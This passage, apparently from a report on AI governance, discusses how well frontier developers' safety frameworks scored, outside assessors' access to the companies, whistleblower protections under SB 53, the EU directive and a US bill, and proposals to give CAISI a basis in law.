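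Shareholders can change the Trust without its consent if a large enough majority agrees. As long as the founders, staff and early investors hold most of the votes, they may have little wish to change it. A stock market listing could gradually shift those votes to people who care more about returns.

### How the frameworks scored in 2025

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI compared the published frameworks of twelve developers by scoring each on 65 criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered how a developer identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The researchers supported each score with quotations and reasons, then combined the scores using weights.

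Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A developer that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal without devising new ones.

The gap was widest in governance, which includes decision-making, audits, board oversight and risk culture. The median there was 20%, while the best existing practices together would have earned 75%. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior officer responsible for risk. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25%, and the other eight companies scored zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero for internal audit. Such roles and procedures could keep a rule working after the people who wrote it leave. They are also relatively easy to copy, because other industries have used them for decades.

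Vague wording makes rules easy for successors to reinterpret. Stelling and colleagues found that many developers say they "may consider" a pause, and that it was often unclear who had the final decision. Every developer scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. A numerical limit would help outsiders notice if new management accepted more risk. The researchers also found that some developers had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

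The scores, though, measure only whether a company's documents contain a commitment, not how good it is. A company may also ignore an excellent framework, or have careful staff despite a poor one. Some of the standards may suit nuclear power better than AI, which lacks decades of accident records from which to set an acceptable level of risk. The scores also predate version 3.0, so they do not show how much Anthropic's rewrite would have lowered its score.

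### Outside assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit outside assessors. By late November, METR had access to Anthropic, and OpenAI had named its first four organisations. These assessors could help a safety rule last because they don't lose their jobs when a company reorganises its safety team, and they can remember what an earlier head of safety promised. But Apollo Research must tell OpenAI before some of its conversations with staff, and employees may hesitate to raise concerns if managers will hear about the conversation.

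Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports offer a useful standard for these contracts. Anthropic excludes organisations that have a financial stake in it and reviewers who have close personal relationships with its staff. It asks for a public report within 30 days and restricts only the disclosure of confidential information, so reviewers may criticise its conduct. A review is compulsory only when the Trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model that could greatly speed up AI research and the public version omits important information.

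The personal-relationship rule may be difficult to satisfy because the field is small and researchers often share friends, houses and employers. Assessors also have a reason to soften their criticism if the company decides whether to invite them back. A fixed term of several years, with payment from a third party, would reduce that pressure. The best test of the arrangement will be whether the company keeps it after an assessor publishes something damaging.

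### What whistleblower laws cover

A law can protect staff who report that their employer has broken its rules, even after the managers who wrote those rules have left. California, the European Union and the sponsors of a federal bill in Congress have drawn the limits of that protection differently:

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | Contractors, most other staff, and disclosures to journalists or outside researchers |
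| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Dangers that break no EU rule |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and substantial and specific dangers to the public | Disclosures to journalists |

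SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can report such risks to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An older California law protects workers who report illegal acts, but a dangerous decision about an AI model may be legal.

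Under these limits, SB 53 could have protected the OpenAI employees described earlier, who reportedly warned executives about unmonitored tests in 2026, if safety was part of their job and they reasonably feared harm on that scale. It would not have covered Mikita Balesni's conversations with an outside researcher, whatever he had said. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably would not have been covered at all.

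The EU directive goes further by protecting people who go public if the authorities fail to act within a set period, usually three months, or if the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. This comes close to the fourth demand in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. But many of the people who know most about frontier models work in the United States for American companies, and may struggle to use the directive's protections.

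Supporters of the US bill, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties, want one national standard. The bill would let workers take a complaint to the Department of Labor and then to court, and employers could not make them give up those rights in a contract. It would also fill two of the largest gaps in the other systems by covering contractors and dangers that are not illegal under existing law.

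Employers reasonably worry that a broad law could protect someone who leaks trade secrets and calls the leak a safety report. Limiting protection to reports made to regulators reduces that risk, but regulators then need enough expertise to understand a complaint and enough independence to act on it.

SB 53 also brings voluntary promises closer to law. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. That sum is tiny for a company with billions in revenue. The rule might even encourage developers to promise less, so that they have fewer commitments to violate. Anthropic now handles its legal duties in a separate compliance document, which leaves it freer to change the Responsible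 Scaling Policy.

### Proposals to put CAISI into law

CAISI still has no statute limiting how far an administration can reshape it. In 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act and a House committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, both of which would have given CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, a basis in law. That October more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged Congress to act before the end of the year. Neither bill became law, and within months a new administration had changed the institute's name and mission.

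Both bills would have kept cooperation with developers voluntary, which helps explain why companies supported them. Moe would have expected such a compromise, which would have given the institute a firmer legal footing but still let developers decline its tests.

The dispute over CAISI's publications in June 2026 suggests that a statute might also include a legal duty to publish, with an exception for findings that would help attackers. President Trump's order let the NSA director decide when to share classified assessments with developers and researchers. Budd wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, but as a senator he could only ask for this in a letter. A duty to publish would have made officials justify each decision to withhold a report.

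A statute could also give CAISI's director a fixed term and require the administration to explain any dismissal to Congress. But legislation would make the agency somewhat less flexible. If Congress had written a detailed list of tests in 2024, CAISI might have spent the next two years running tests that missed the models' most serious dangers. Congress could avoid much of this problem by specifying the agency's task and its duty to report in law, while leaving the choice of tests to its staff.

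Establishing CAISI by statute would not protect it from losing staff. Congress created CISA, the cybersecurity agency, by statute in 2018, but the agency still lost many employees in 2025. To keep its specialists, CAISI would also need enough annual funding from Congress and an administration willing to spend it on them.
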